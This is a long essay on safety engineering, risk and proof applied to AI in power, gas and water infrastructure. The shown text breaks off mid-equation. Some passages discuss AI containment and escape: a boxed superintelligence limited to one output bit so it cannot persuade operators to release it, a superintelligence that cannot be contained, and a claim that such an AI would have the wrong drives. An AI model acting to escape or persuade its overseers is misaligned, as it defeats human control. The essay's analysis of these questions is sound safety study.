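# Perfect safety, acceptable risk and AI in critical infrastructure

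## What do safety, risk and critical infrastructure mean?

Safety engineering tries to keep technology from injuring people or damaging the things they depend on. Safety engineers estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, take measures against it, and then ask whether the remaining danger is small enough to accept. They do not promise that nothing will ever go wrong. Engineers have long worked this way on bridges, trains and nuclear reactors. They now have to do the same with artificial intelligence (AI), because companies that supply power, gas and water have begun to use it in their daily operations. Arguments about how safe such systems can and should be often become confused early, because "safe" and "risk" each have several meanings.

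### Hazard, harm and risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains the basic terms to its new staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the standard to which British law holds employers.) It defines a hazard as something that can cause adverse effects. Its example is water on a staircase, which is a hazard because someone could slip on it and fall. The water is just as much a hazard at night, when the building is empty. The harm is the injury that results if someone does slip, such as a broken wrist.

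A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause damage, together with a measure of that damage. The owner of the staircase needs to know both, because a one in a thousand chance of a bruise is a much smaller risk than a one in a thousand chance of a broken neck. The likelihood can be a probability or a frequency. HSE gives an example of each: a worker in Great Britain has a less than one in 100,000 chance per year of a fatal accident at work, and about 1,500 workers a year suffer a major but non-fatal injury from moving machinery.

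Risk analysts often use "risk" to mean likelihood multiplied by severity. This gives an expectation value, such as the expected number of deaths per year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this usage entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor safety in 1975, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one. The product is convenient, but it discards information. Suppose a staircase has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing one person, and a footbridge has a one in a million chance each year of collapsing and killing a hundred. Both give 0.0001 expected deaths a year, though few people would consider the dangers the same. This is a good reason to keep likelihood and severity separate for as long as possible.

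Suppose the owner mops the stairs, fixes non-slip strips to the treads and puts up a handrail. People will fall less often, and some who slip will catch the rail and hurt themselves less. Some risk remains, which engineers call the residual risk. HSE tells its staff that a risk can never be entirely eliminated unless the activity stops, and admits that many people find this uncomfortable.

Deciding what should count as a harm is harder than the staircase example suggests. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, points out in *Safe Design* (2006) that people hold a bridge's designers responsible if it collapses. But people also climb on the arches, dive from the deck, throw things at the boats below and commit suicide by jumping, and traditionally people have not held the designers responsible for most of this. One can argue that they should, since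 designers can often solve problems that later users cannot. But no designer can foresee every use and misuse. Either way, calling something "safe" is incomplete without saying what it is safe against.

The same difficulty is acute in discussions of AI. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" has widened there, compared with its meaning in safety science, to include both milder harms and new kinds of harm. The older, narrower meaning is largely adequate for power stations and waterworks, where the harms in question are deaths, injuries, wrecked equipment and the loss of a service that people need.

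### Known odds and unknown ones

Decision theorists distinguish decisions under risk, where the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, from decisions under uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or too imprecise to use. Hansson's example of risk is the roulette table, where anyone can work out the odds, and his example of uncertainty is the choice between two dinner parties. Similarly, a building owner who has kept an accident book for twenty years can say roughly how often people fall on the stairs, but could not do so for a newly installed staircase made of a novel material. Uncertainty also includes cases in which people do not know all the possible outcomes.

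HSE uses "risk" to mean a quantity that combines likelihood and severity, while decision theorists use it to describe how much the decision-maker knows. The first sense is more useful for discussing infrastructure, as long as one remembers that a risk figure is no more reliable than the knowledge behind it.

On Hansson's account, that knowledge is almost never complete. Strictly speaking, it is complete only for idealized dice, coins and roulette wheels. Engineers may have a good failure rate for a valve from long experience, but some doubt remains about whether the rate is correct, and more about whether it applies to the plant where they now want to install the valve. For other matters, such as how people will change their behaviour in response to a new design, they have no meaningful number at all. Drivers whose cars had better brakes, for example, drove faster or braked later. It is also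 hard to assign a probability to unexpected failures in new materials or complex new software, and a type of failure that nobody has thought of is always possible.

Hansson reports that structural engineers make a bridge stronger than their calculations require to guard against five things: heavier loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, an unknown way of failing, and human error. The first two can often be given probabilities, although even there data are sparse at the extremes. Two statistical curves can fit the ordinary samples of steel equally well and still give very different estimates of how often a very weak sample occurs, which is the kind that brings down a bridge. The other three are mistakes in the theory or its application, and Hansson remarks that it is hard to see how a calculation could be adjusted for the possibility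 that it is itself wrong.

Suppose experts put the chance of a serious accident at one in a million per year, but there is one chance in a thousand that their model is badly mistaken and the true figure is one in a hundred. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000 per year, ten times the experts' figure. Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may well be the dominant part of the danger in a complex technology, and that taking it into account is not a sign of irrationality.

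Not everyone accepts that uncertainty is a separate category. On the Bayesian view of rationality, a rational person assigns a definite probability to every statement about the world, so all uncertainty becomes probability. Hansson objects that no human being could manage so many connected probabilities. Engineers question a few parts of a design at a time and take the reliability of the rest for granted. The arithmetic above is a Bayesian calculation, a method that can handle a doubt somebody has already put into words. A failure that nobody has thought of is left out, except perhaps as part of a single probability for "something else", and there is little evidence for setting that figure.

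### Safe, and known to be safe

In everyday speech, "safe" tends to mean that no harm will occur, but engineers mean something weaker. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* calls the everyday notion absolute safety, the certainty that accidents and other harms will not happen. In engineering practice, people can approach this ideal but never fully reach it. They can achieve relative safety, where harm is unlikely but still possible. Regulations and standards require various levels of relative safety, most of them high. *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk*, a 2006 paper by Hansson and the philosophers Niklas Möller and Martin Peterson, draws the same distinction, counting a thing as absolutely safe only if it poses no risk.

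Both notions are useful, and Hansson thinks confusing them is a common cause of misunderstanding between experts and the public. An engineer who calls a staircase safe means that falls are rare and mostly minor, but a tenant may take it to mean that nobody will fall. When somebody does fall, the tenant concludes that the engineer was lying or incompetent, though the claim may have been true.

A separate distinction is between whether a thing is safe, which depends on the thing, and whether anyone knows it is safe, which depends on the evidence. Something can be safe without the evidence showing it, or can appear safe when it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the grass snake, which has no poison. A walker who does not know this is uncertain about being poisoned, even though there is no risk of it.

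Before air bags came into wide use around 1990, safety engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design to the results. Inflating air bags still caused a considerable number of injuries on the road, most of them minor, because even careful testing had not included everything that happens in actual cars. Engineers then studied the real accidents and made such injuries substantially rarer and less severe.

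A clean record does not prove safety either. Hansson imagines a thousand people exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent, adding five cases to about a hundred. In a group of this size, the number of cases would vary by nine or ten from chance alone, so no study of those thousand people could reveal the harm.

How much evidence a person needs before claiming to know something also depends on what is at stake. In another of Hansson's examples, a gun owner looking for mislaid ammunition opens a revolver, checks it carefully and finds it empty. The owner may fairly claim to know that it is unloaded. But if somebody else then points it at the owner's head and asks to pull the trigger, the owner may reasonably refuse. A mistake that would have been trivial during the search would now be fatal, so the same check is no longer enough.

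### Critical infrastructure

Governments give special status to the systems whose failure would be worst. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* sets out the American definition, which comes from a 2001 statute. It covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", that are so vital to the country that their incapacity or destruction would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition considers the severity of a failure rather than its likelihood, so a dam that is very unlikely to fail qualifies as readily as a shaky one if its loss would be bad enough.

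The official list has 16 sectors. They include energy, water and wastewater, transportation systems and communications, as well as healthcare and chemicals. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* describes them as parts of a complex, interconnected ecosystem. (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the federal body that helps owners protect them.)

AI is not a sector of its own on that list, but a report published in August called for it to become one, with CISA as the agency responsible for protecting models and data centers (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). That proposal would treat AI itself as critical infrastructure, whereas a program that helps run a power grid is used in infrastructure that already counts as critical, whatever Congress or the White House decides about the AI industry.

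### Three roles for AI

On September 17, 2026, New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, ordered electric, gas and water companies to report all their uses of AI within 60 days. Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the commission defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" to pursue goals set by people. The uses of AI in infrastructure can be divided the same way, into forecasting, advising a human operator and acting on the equipment directly.

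Forecasting is a well-established use of AI in the power sector. Utilities in New York already use AI to predict outages and electricity use, according to Walton, and Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists load and weather forecasting among the industry's current uses of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Planners use forecasts to decide how much power to have ready or where to send repair crews, so a wrong forecast does damage through their decisions rather than by directly operating equipment. Many other uses are even further from the controls. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, mentions customer service and facility inspections.

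GridOptions is an AI tool with an advisory role, used in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision aids to be used in such a room. It helps prevent congestion, which occurs when too much power flows through too few lines. Operators can relieve a congested line by changing how lines and busbars are connected, so that current takes other routes, but there are a great many ways to do this. GridOptions searches for plans up to a day ahead, scores them on grid security and on how complicated they are to carry out, and deliberately keeps several different ones. Operators see the advantages and disadvantages of each plan side by side, rather than a single recommendation to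 accept or reject. The designers hope that this will make people less likely to follow the tool blindly or to ignore it.

People then choose the plan and carry it out. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call this "AI-assisted full human control". They distinguish it from joint decision-making, in which the human and the AI can both act, and from full AI-based control, in which the operator directs automatic functions but doesn't normally intervene in them. They want evidence that GridOptions is reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries it in a more autonomous mode, and they write that it still needs a way to quantify its uncertainty. The 2026 review *Power Grid Topology Control* also describes GridOptions as a decision support tool.

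AI already plays the third role at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, which belongs to the oil company Aramco. In October 2025 the Japanese automation firm Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were directly controlling the plant's acid gas removal, the step that strips acidic gases out of raw natural gas. The agents learned on a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score for good results. Yokogawa evaluated their reliability on the simulator before connecting them to the real plant. It then introduced them in three phases through the plant's existing control system, so that its safety functions stayed in place. Yokogawa reports that, in early results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acidic gases) and about 5 per cent less electricity, and operators intervened manually far less often.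 The company says this type of AI can handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not encountered before.

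## Can only a system that does nothing be known to be perfectly safe?

Leaving Yokogawa's agents on the simulator would have been the surest way to keep them from damaging the gas plant at Fadhili, but then they would have saved no steam. People who work with computers have often generalized this trade-off, arguing that anything useful might do harm, so only a system that does nothing can be known to be perfectly safe. Nobody can be certain that a working system is perfectly safe, but the argument overstates the safety of systems that do nothing, and people sometimes draw conclusions from it that do not follow.

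### A computer in concrete

The best-known version of this idea began as a joke about security. Dewdney's March 1989 column in *Scientific American*, *Of worms, viruses and Core War*, quoted Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University. Spafford said a truly secure system would have to be "powered off, cast in a block of concrete" and shut in a lead-lined room under armed guard, "and even then I have my doubts".

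Spafford had recently analysed the Internet worm, a self-copying program released on November 2, 1988, that had reached more than 1,000 computers by the end of the next day. It spread partly by sending a routine service on the target machine more data than the service had room for, so that the excess spilled into an area reserved for instructions. Programmers soon fixed most of the weaknesses it used, but Spafford remained worried. Dewdney suggested a theoretical reason for concern. The computer scientist Fred Cohen had established that no program can detect every conceivable virus. Programmers can defend a machine against any given virus, but other viruses can get around that defence.

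Yao (1986) had already made a similar joke in *Slaying Gould dragon with a wooden horse*, telling an online discussion group that a secure system would have to lie at the centre of the earth, or in the sun. Yao was objecting to a company's claim that it had solved security with hardware and software, and argued that any real solution also had to include training people.

These remarks are about security, which means protection against people who intend harm. Safety also covers accidents. Unlike a storm, an intruder searches for the one case the designers missed, so a perfectly safe staircase could be possible even if a perfectly secure computer is not. *Absolute Safety*, from In Compliance, describes a counterpart for accidents, a man in a straitjacket in a padded cell, who would be "pretty close to absolute safety" because neither the room nor his own movements could injure him.

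Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, applied the idea to AI in *Safe but useless*, a 2016 entry on the wiki Arbital. People raise the objection "safe but useless" against a proposed safety measure that would work only if taken so far that the AI could no longer do anything worthwhile. Yudkowsky compares this with scissors. Safety scissors that are just sharp enough to cut paper can still cause injury if somebody tries hard enough. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them safer, but then they no longer cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that justifies the design only if somebody can name a very useful purpose for cut clay. For studying the problem mathematically, Yudkowsky suggests a rock as the ideal model of an agent with maximal safety and minimal usefulness.

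The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, reached the milder conclusion that perfectly safe algorithmic systems are not possible but safer ones are. It stated the impossibility as a fact, without arguing for it, in its announcement of a policy brief on safer algorithmic systems (ACM, 2023). It recommended research on better testing, audit trails and monitoring, along with a culture of safety inside organisations and independent oversight.

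An argument for it could go as follows.

1. A useful system changes something that people care about.
2. Any such change can do harm in some circumstances.
3. Nobody can list all those circumstances in advance.
4. Therefore, nobody can rule out harm with certainty.

If this is right, only a system that changes nothing could escape.

### Sea walls and pocket calculators

The claim that a useful system must change something is hard to deny if "changes something" means making a difference from what would have happened without the system. If everything that people care about would have gone the same way without the system, they had no use for it. A sea wall changes something in this sense even though it just stands there, because the sea would come in without it.

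It is less obvious that every such change can do harm. A pocket calculator is useful even though it only displays digits and cannot move, spend money or send a message. *Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on building systems with machine learning, says that software can cause harm either by acting directly, as when a controller accelerates a vehicle, or by presenting results that people act on, as when medical software suggests an unsafe radiation treatment to a physician. The calculator's design prevents almost all direct harm, but people still act on its results. A nurse who types a patient's weight with the decimal point in the wrong place may give ten times the right dose, even though the calculator worked perfectly.

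The nurse may be to blame, but the argument is only about whether using the system can end in harm, and here it did. The argument therefore applies to the calculator, as it would to a pencil. If "can do harm in some circumstances" covers every chain of events that anyone can imagine, the premise is true of everything and gives no information about how likely or how bad the harm is. Limiting a system's effects makes a large difference to both. A calculator can harm a patient only through a person, who has a chance to notice that the dose looks absurd.

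Yudkowsky's entry includes an AI version of the calculator. In it, an untrusted superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, can send its operators only one bit, a yes or no, at a set time. A yes means that a separate program has checked a proof of some theorem from the standard axioms of set theory. The AI could strategically withhold a proof, but it would have great difficulty faking a yes, and a single bit leaves it little room to persuade its operators to release it. Yudkowsky thinks this AI is probably completely safe but of little use, since nobody knows how to save the world by learning that certain theorems are provable.

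That is a very high standard of usefulness. Mathematicians would be delighted to have such a machine, so by ordinary standards Yudkowsky has described a useful system with a very small capacity for harm. Some capacity remains, because criminals might learn from a true theorem that a code is breakable. The example suggests that usefulness and danger do not have to rise together at a fixed rate, and that how much safety a designer must give up depends on the job.

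### Listing what can go wrong

The air bags and bridges described earlier are good evidence that designers fail to foresee some circumstances. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, defends a stronger claim, that no specification of harm given to an AI system could ever be complete. Young's argument uses information theory. Let O be the true division of situations into harmful and harmless, and let I be the information in the system's specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about whether a situation is harmful before consulting the specification. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

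I(O;I) < H(O),

so some uncertainty always remains. In an invented example, people who label 1,000 medical emergencies disagree enough to give an entropy of 0.8 bits, the system's predictions capture 0.4 bits, and the other 0.4 are the gap.

The proof is weak because Young infers that true harm must contain information the specification lacks from the fact that it is external to the specification. A photocopy is external to the original and can still contain every word of it. In simple cases, such as whether a beam will bend too far under a given load, a short rule may capture everything that matters. Young's examples are more persuasive than the theorem. Chemotherapy may harm a dying patient but help one it could cure. Doctors who must choose between five moderately injured people and one severely injured person may disagree about which choice does less harm, even if they can predict every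 medical outcome. People may discover an algorithm's bias only after years of use.

Young's examples are mostly about disagreement over what counts as harm. Young accepts that structural engineers are better off, because they can measure their materials and the gap between specification and reality is "small and quantifiable". Critical infrastructure is closer to structural engineering in this respect, because hardly anyone disputes that a flooded town is a harm. The difficulty is foreseeing everything that could lead to it.

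Safety researchers disagree about how far good design can overcome this difficulty. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design* (2020) describes the view of Nancy Leveson, a leading safety researcher, that engineers should build controls into a design to eliminate or mitigate its hazards. For Leveson, an accident is always due to a design error, because the design did not effectively control some hazard. Many in resilience engineering reply that design alone cannot make a system safe. Even if Leveson is right about the cause of accidents, it does not follow that designers can ever be sure beforehand that they have found every hazard.

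However, designers do not always need a complete list. They can often exclude a whole kind of harm by limiting what a system is able to do. For example, foam rubber around the blades of a pair of scissors prevents cuts to every user, so nobody has to list the occasions when a cut might happen. The foam protects only against the harm the designers had in mind, and a toddler could still choke on it. So the argument is strong against a promise that a system will never do harm of any kind, but much weaker if the promise covers only one particular kind.

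Even the narrower promise depends on beliefs about how the world works, which may be wrong. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose an engineer assumes ideal transistors and correctly proves from a computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot change memory cell 2. On a real computer, the program can still change cell 2 without writing to it, through an attack called rowhammer. The program rapidly rewrites cells 1 and 3, on either side, which disturbs cell 2 electromagnetically.

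*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) aims for high-assurance quantitative guarantees, such as a very low upper limit on the probability of harm. It proposes combining a formal specification of safety, a model of the world and a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as modelled. An error in the world model, like the engineer's mistake about transistors, would undermine the guarantee. Proof also has mathematical limits. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

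If beliefs about the physical world can always be mistaken, nobody can rule out harm with certainty. This is enough to establish the argument's conclusion without any of its premises. But it is as true of a rock as of a power station, so a system that does nothing can't be known to be perfectly safe either. Spafford still had doubts about the computer in concrete, and was more careful on this point than many who have repeated the joke.

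### When doing nothing does harm

Yudkowsky's rock works well as a model of an agent because a rock has no goals and cannot deceive anyone. But a rock is also a physical object that can roll down a hillside onto a road. Even if gravity causes the damage, the rock is still a danger to people living under a cliff, so engineers put up nets to catch it.

Some machines are most dangerous when they do nothing. If a ventilator stops, a patient who cannot breathe without it will die. If a flood pump stops during a storm, people may drown. The man in the padded cell also depends on a system of people and supplies that must keep working, since he will die of thirst in a few days unless somebody brings him water.

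The Internet worm did this kind of harm too. According to Dewdney, it filled the machines' memory and slowed them down without attacking files or other programs, and the immense damage was lost time. Spafford's precautions, including the block of concrete, would protect any secrets inside a computer, but they would also stop anyone from using it, making permanent the kind of harm that the worm did for a few days.

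It also matters whether people have come to rely on a system. If nobody had ever installed the flood pump, the low ground might have stayed empty, and a storm would have flooded some fields. Once the pump has kept the ground dry for thirty years, there may be a thousand houses on it, and stopping the pump is far worse than never having built it. Engineers therefore try to give a system a safe state, a harmless condition they can put it in when it fails. Switching off is a safe state for a paper shredder, but not for a pump that keeps houses from flooding.

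### Safe against what?

A rock seems perfectly safe partly because nobody has said what it would mean for a rock to fail. David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, thinks many claims about safety are empty for the same reason. Manheim's *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023) starts from verification, the engineering process of checking that a system meets its requirements, which makes sense only if the system could fail to meet them. A metal rod, for example, is rated for a certain load, for a certain time, within a certain range of temperatures, so engineers can test whether it is fit for a particular use. Manheim wrote that nobody had anything like such a specification for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Without one, Manheim argued, it was meaningless to verify that a model was safe, and anyone who released the model was releasing an unsafe one.

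Several readers objected to the claim that a model without a standard is unsafe. One pointed out that if a rod meets the standard for a car part, a car with the same rod would be just as safe if nobody had ever written the standard. Another observed that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe, though there is no standard for grizzlies, and that a simple web page doesn't become unsafe for lack of a certificate. These are good objections, because whether a thing is safe is separate from whether anybody knows it. Manheim accepted that distinction and argued more narrowly that if nobody can say in which specific ways a system might be unsafe, nobody can claim that it is safe in those ways. An informal idea of failure is enough for this, but Manheim complained that people in machine learning often did not have even that, and called a system safe because nobody had convinced them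 that it would hurt anyone.

The narrower thesis is convincing, and safety engineers already work this way. Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World* defines accidents and unacceptable losses before hazards in its chapter on fundamentals. Defining losses first is useful even for inert objects. A rock is perfectly safe only as long as it isn't used for anything, since a rock that holds a door open fails if it lets the door slam, and a rock in a breakwater fails if a storm shifts it.

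Whether a system counts as safe can also depend on the definition of safety. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from CASMI, a centre at Northwestern University, lists several things people might mean by a safe AI system: it does no harm to humans, it does more good than harm, or it does less harm than the system it replaces. Suppose an AI controller lets the flood pump stop twice in ten years, where the old controller let it stop five times. If each stoppage floods someone's home, the new controller is unsafe by the first definition but, other things being equal, safe by the third.

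A definition of failure usually has to cover more than the AI model. One of Manheim's readers argued that, exotic cases aside, only applications of models can be unsafe, not the models themselves. *AI safety category error* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) summarises a post making a similar point by Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at the Harvard center. Snover argues that talk of "AI safety" treats AI as a whole system when it is a component of one, and that people should build safe systems instead of waiting for AI to be safe. This applies well to infrastructure, where a forecast that is wrong by ten per cent may be harmless to a utility with plenty of reserve power but cause a blackout at one without it.

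### Unequal risks and things worth building

All that remains of the argument is that nobody can be certain that a system, working or inert, will never do harm of any kind. One practical consequence is the lesson Hansson takes from the *Titanic*, that dividing a hull into watertight compartments is no excuse for having fewer lifeboats. If the builders could have known for certain that the ship would never sink, the lifeboats would only have taken up deck space.

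Systems that fall short of perfect safety can still differ greatly in risk. A plant with a one in ten chance of a serious accident each year can expect one about once a decade, while a plant with a one in a million chance can expect one about once in a million years. Ben Shneiderman, the lead author of the ACM brief, told VentureBeat that the model for AI should be civil aviation, which still has risks but which people generally accept as safe. Shneiderman added that the effort put into safety has to rise as the risks grow.

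GovCDOIQ's *ACM Issues TechBrief on the Need for Safer Algorithmic Systems* reproduces a passage from the brief stating that risks grow as flawed algorithmic decisions become more consequential, for example in hiring or lending, and reach "unacceptable levels in life-critical applications" such as medicine and transportation. This is more sensibly read as meaning that a flaw people can tolerate in a search engine may be intolerable in an aircraft, and that the aircraft's designers must do much more to prevent it. Taken literally, the passage would make the software that helps to fly airliners unacceptable, which is hard to square with Shneiderman's praise of aviation.

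Aviation also shows that a safe system can be built from imperfect parts. A former Boeing engineer, writing on the website of the software company Digital Mars, explains that nobody can create a component that cannot fail, and that getting closer to perfection becomes exponentially more expensive. Boeing's engineers still made flying remarkably safe. One common method is to add a backup. If a part fails on one flight in 1,000 and its backup fails just as often, both will fail on the same flight about once in a million flights, provided that nothing disables both at once.

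A system can be worth building even if it cannot be known to be perfectly safe. *What is hazardous?* (Healy, 1978) lists six factors for deciding which risks are acceptable. The first is that "nothing is absolutely safe", and another is that there must be a compensating benefit for taking any risk. A rule against everything that might do harm would prohibit ventilators, flood pumps and lifeboats, and people would die for lack of them. The rule would also fail to rule out harm, because deciding not to build something is no more certain to be harmless than deciding to build it.

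Being unable to know that a system is perfectly safe doesn't excuse its flaws either. If a manufacturer answers every criticism with "nothing is perfectly safe", that answer applies equally to all its competitors' products, including much safer ones.

### Extreme danger without a demand for proof

Opponents of a technology sometimes appear to demand certainty when they are making a different claim. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's knowledge, everyone will die. Some readers take this as a demand for provably safe AI. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they don't want humanity to wait for a proof that a superintelligence will be good, because such a proof is probably impossible even in principle and probably wouldn't be worth it even if it were possible. They also write that they approve of society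 taking justified risks.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on how large they think the danger is. They think developers would be growing a superintelligence whose drives relate only tangentially to what its operators intend, and that this is "the sort of thing that goes wrong by default". If AI were a car, they write, they would be shouting that it was heading for a cliff, not asking the driver to pull over because of faulty seatbelts and airbags.

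The inert-system argument, as far as it holds, is compatible with this position but does not support it. Nobody can be certain that a superintelligence would be safe, but the same is true of a staircase, and that uncertainty does not make either likely to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares need separate evidence that such an AI would have the wrong drives and that people could not correct it in time. Anyone who disagrees has to answer that evidence, and pointing out that all technology carries some risk does not answer it. Their claim is also about vastly superhuman AI, so applying it to a utility's load forecaster or the agents at Fadhili would require evidence about those systems.

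## How much can proof and testing show about a working system?

Engineers can gather evidence about a system by proving things about its design, or by running it and counting how often it fails. Assurance is their term for this evidence and the reasoning that connects it to a claim that the system will rarely or never fail in a harmful way. A proof can cover every possible input, but it applies to a description of the system. Testing the real machine provides direct evidence only about the conditions of the test. Both methods can establish far more than the inert-system argument implies, but both become weaker when the system contains AI.

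### One checker for every program

No program can correctly report, for every other program, whether it will ever do harm. This follows from Rice's theorem, discussed earlier as a limit on proof. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same limit applies to every property of a program's behaviour except the trivial ones, which either all programs have or none do.

The theorem rests on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure answers this correctly for every program. For any proposed procedure, someone can write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program loops forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "loops forever", so the procedure is wrong about it either way.

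Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) applied the halting problem to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, illustrates their argument with a program that first runs a second program and then calls an unsafe function, such as one that opens a floodgate. As long as the second program doesn't open the floodgate itself, the gate opens if and only if the second program halts. A checker that could always tell whether the gate will open could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker exists.

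The second program might search the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stop if it finds one. The floodgate would then open only if the conjecture is false. A perfect safety checker would have to settle that conjecture and every other conjecture that such a search could test.

Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI, because it would be general enough to run any program. CSER accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but an engineer usually wants to know about one particular program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

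Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this, so they assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as subroutines. CSER answered that engineers could in principle build the AI so that it does not run them. CSER added that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, yet hardly anyone calls people unpredictable in principle.

CSER is right about the logic. Its point about subroutines is less reassuring for general-purpose AI than in 2021, because developers now routinely let AI agents write and run programs. It still applies to a controller whose only outputs are a few valve positions. Rice's theorem also concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory. A real controller has a finite number of states, which an engineer could in principle check, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, far too many to check one by one. Such size and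 complexity are the usual obstacles to proving things about a large program. CSER itself warns that complex programs may have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice.

### A checker that can say "don't know"

Rice's theorem does not rule out a checker that can leave some programs undecided. For example, a checker could approve only programs that contain no instruction to open the floodgate and return no verdict on the rest. It would never approve a program that opens the gate, but it would also fail to approve many harmless ones.

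In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) examine how this kind of caution limits what a system can do. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, so that it either answers correctly or abstains. Trust is the assumption that the system is safe. A system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving each problem that a human can provably solve. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time.

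The proof is close to Turing's. Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs always halt. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program G that runs A on G itself. If A outputs that G always halts, G loops forever. Otherwise G halts at once. A safe A never outputs that G halts, because that output would be false, and so G halts. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can follow this reasoning to prove that G halts, while A can never give the correct answer. This simple version works for a system that always responds and uses no randomness, and Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to others. They prove similar results for planning, for finding paths through networks, and for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers.

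The theorem has little to do with physical danger, because "safe" here means truthful. A perfectly truthful system could still give correct instructions for flooding a town. The standard for AGI is also extremely strict, since one unsolved puzzle disqualifies a system, even if the puzzle is about the system itself. A grid-planning tool that abstained on G would plan the grid just as well.

The human's advantage over A is also smaller than it looks, because the human's proof assumes that A is safe. Nothing in the theorem prevents A from stating, correctly, that G halts *if* A is safe. People would also have trouble with a puzzle built around their own judgements. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general. They say that real systems could rely on looser definitions of safety and trust, to which the theorem does not apply.

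### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known proof about a particular program concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that decides which other programs may use the memory, the processor and the attached devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code match a specification, written in formal logic, of what the kernel may do in response to any request. A computer checked every step of the proof.

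The proof covers every input and every sequence of requests, which testing could not do. It rules out whole classes of error in the kernel, including the kind of overflow that the 1988 Internet worm used to break into computers.

Klein and colleagues had to assume that the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions), about 600 lines of assembly code, and the hardware all work correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking the machine instructions themselves. The assumption about hardware remained, and the rowhammer attack violates it by changing a memory cell without writing to it.

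Such a proof also depends on the specification being right. If the specification let every program read every other program's data, a kernel that leaked data between programs would still satisfy it. The seL4 team reduced this risk by proving that, in a suitable configuration, the kernel keeps programs from reading or changing data without permission, but these proofs do not cover secrets that leak through the timing of the kernel's responses.

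The seL4 proof covers only the kernel. If a program running on seL4 sends a command to stop the wrong flood pump, the kernel will correctly pass it on. This limits how far proofs can make infrastructure safe, because the harm happens outside the computer.

It is harder to prove things about AI models than about kernels, partly because the models are larger and partly because their correct behavior is harder to specify. A kernel's designers can write down what should happen after each request, but nobody has a comparable specification for good advice to a grid operator. Engineers can often specify something narrower, such as that a valve must never open beyond a certain point, and put a small conventional program between the AI and the valve to enforce it. They may then be able to prove that this program works whatever the AI's output is. The proof would not show whether the AI's choices within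 the permitted range are good.

### Waiting for a failure

Testing requires no knowledge of how a system works inside, so engineers can use it on a neural network as easily as on a valve. But testing for very rare failures takes a very long time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take for a system that should have only a one-in-a-billion (10^-9) probability of failure during a ten-hour mission.

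Suppose the software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is then

1 − e^(−λt).

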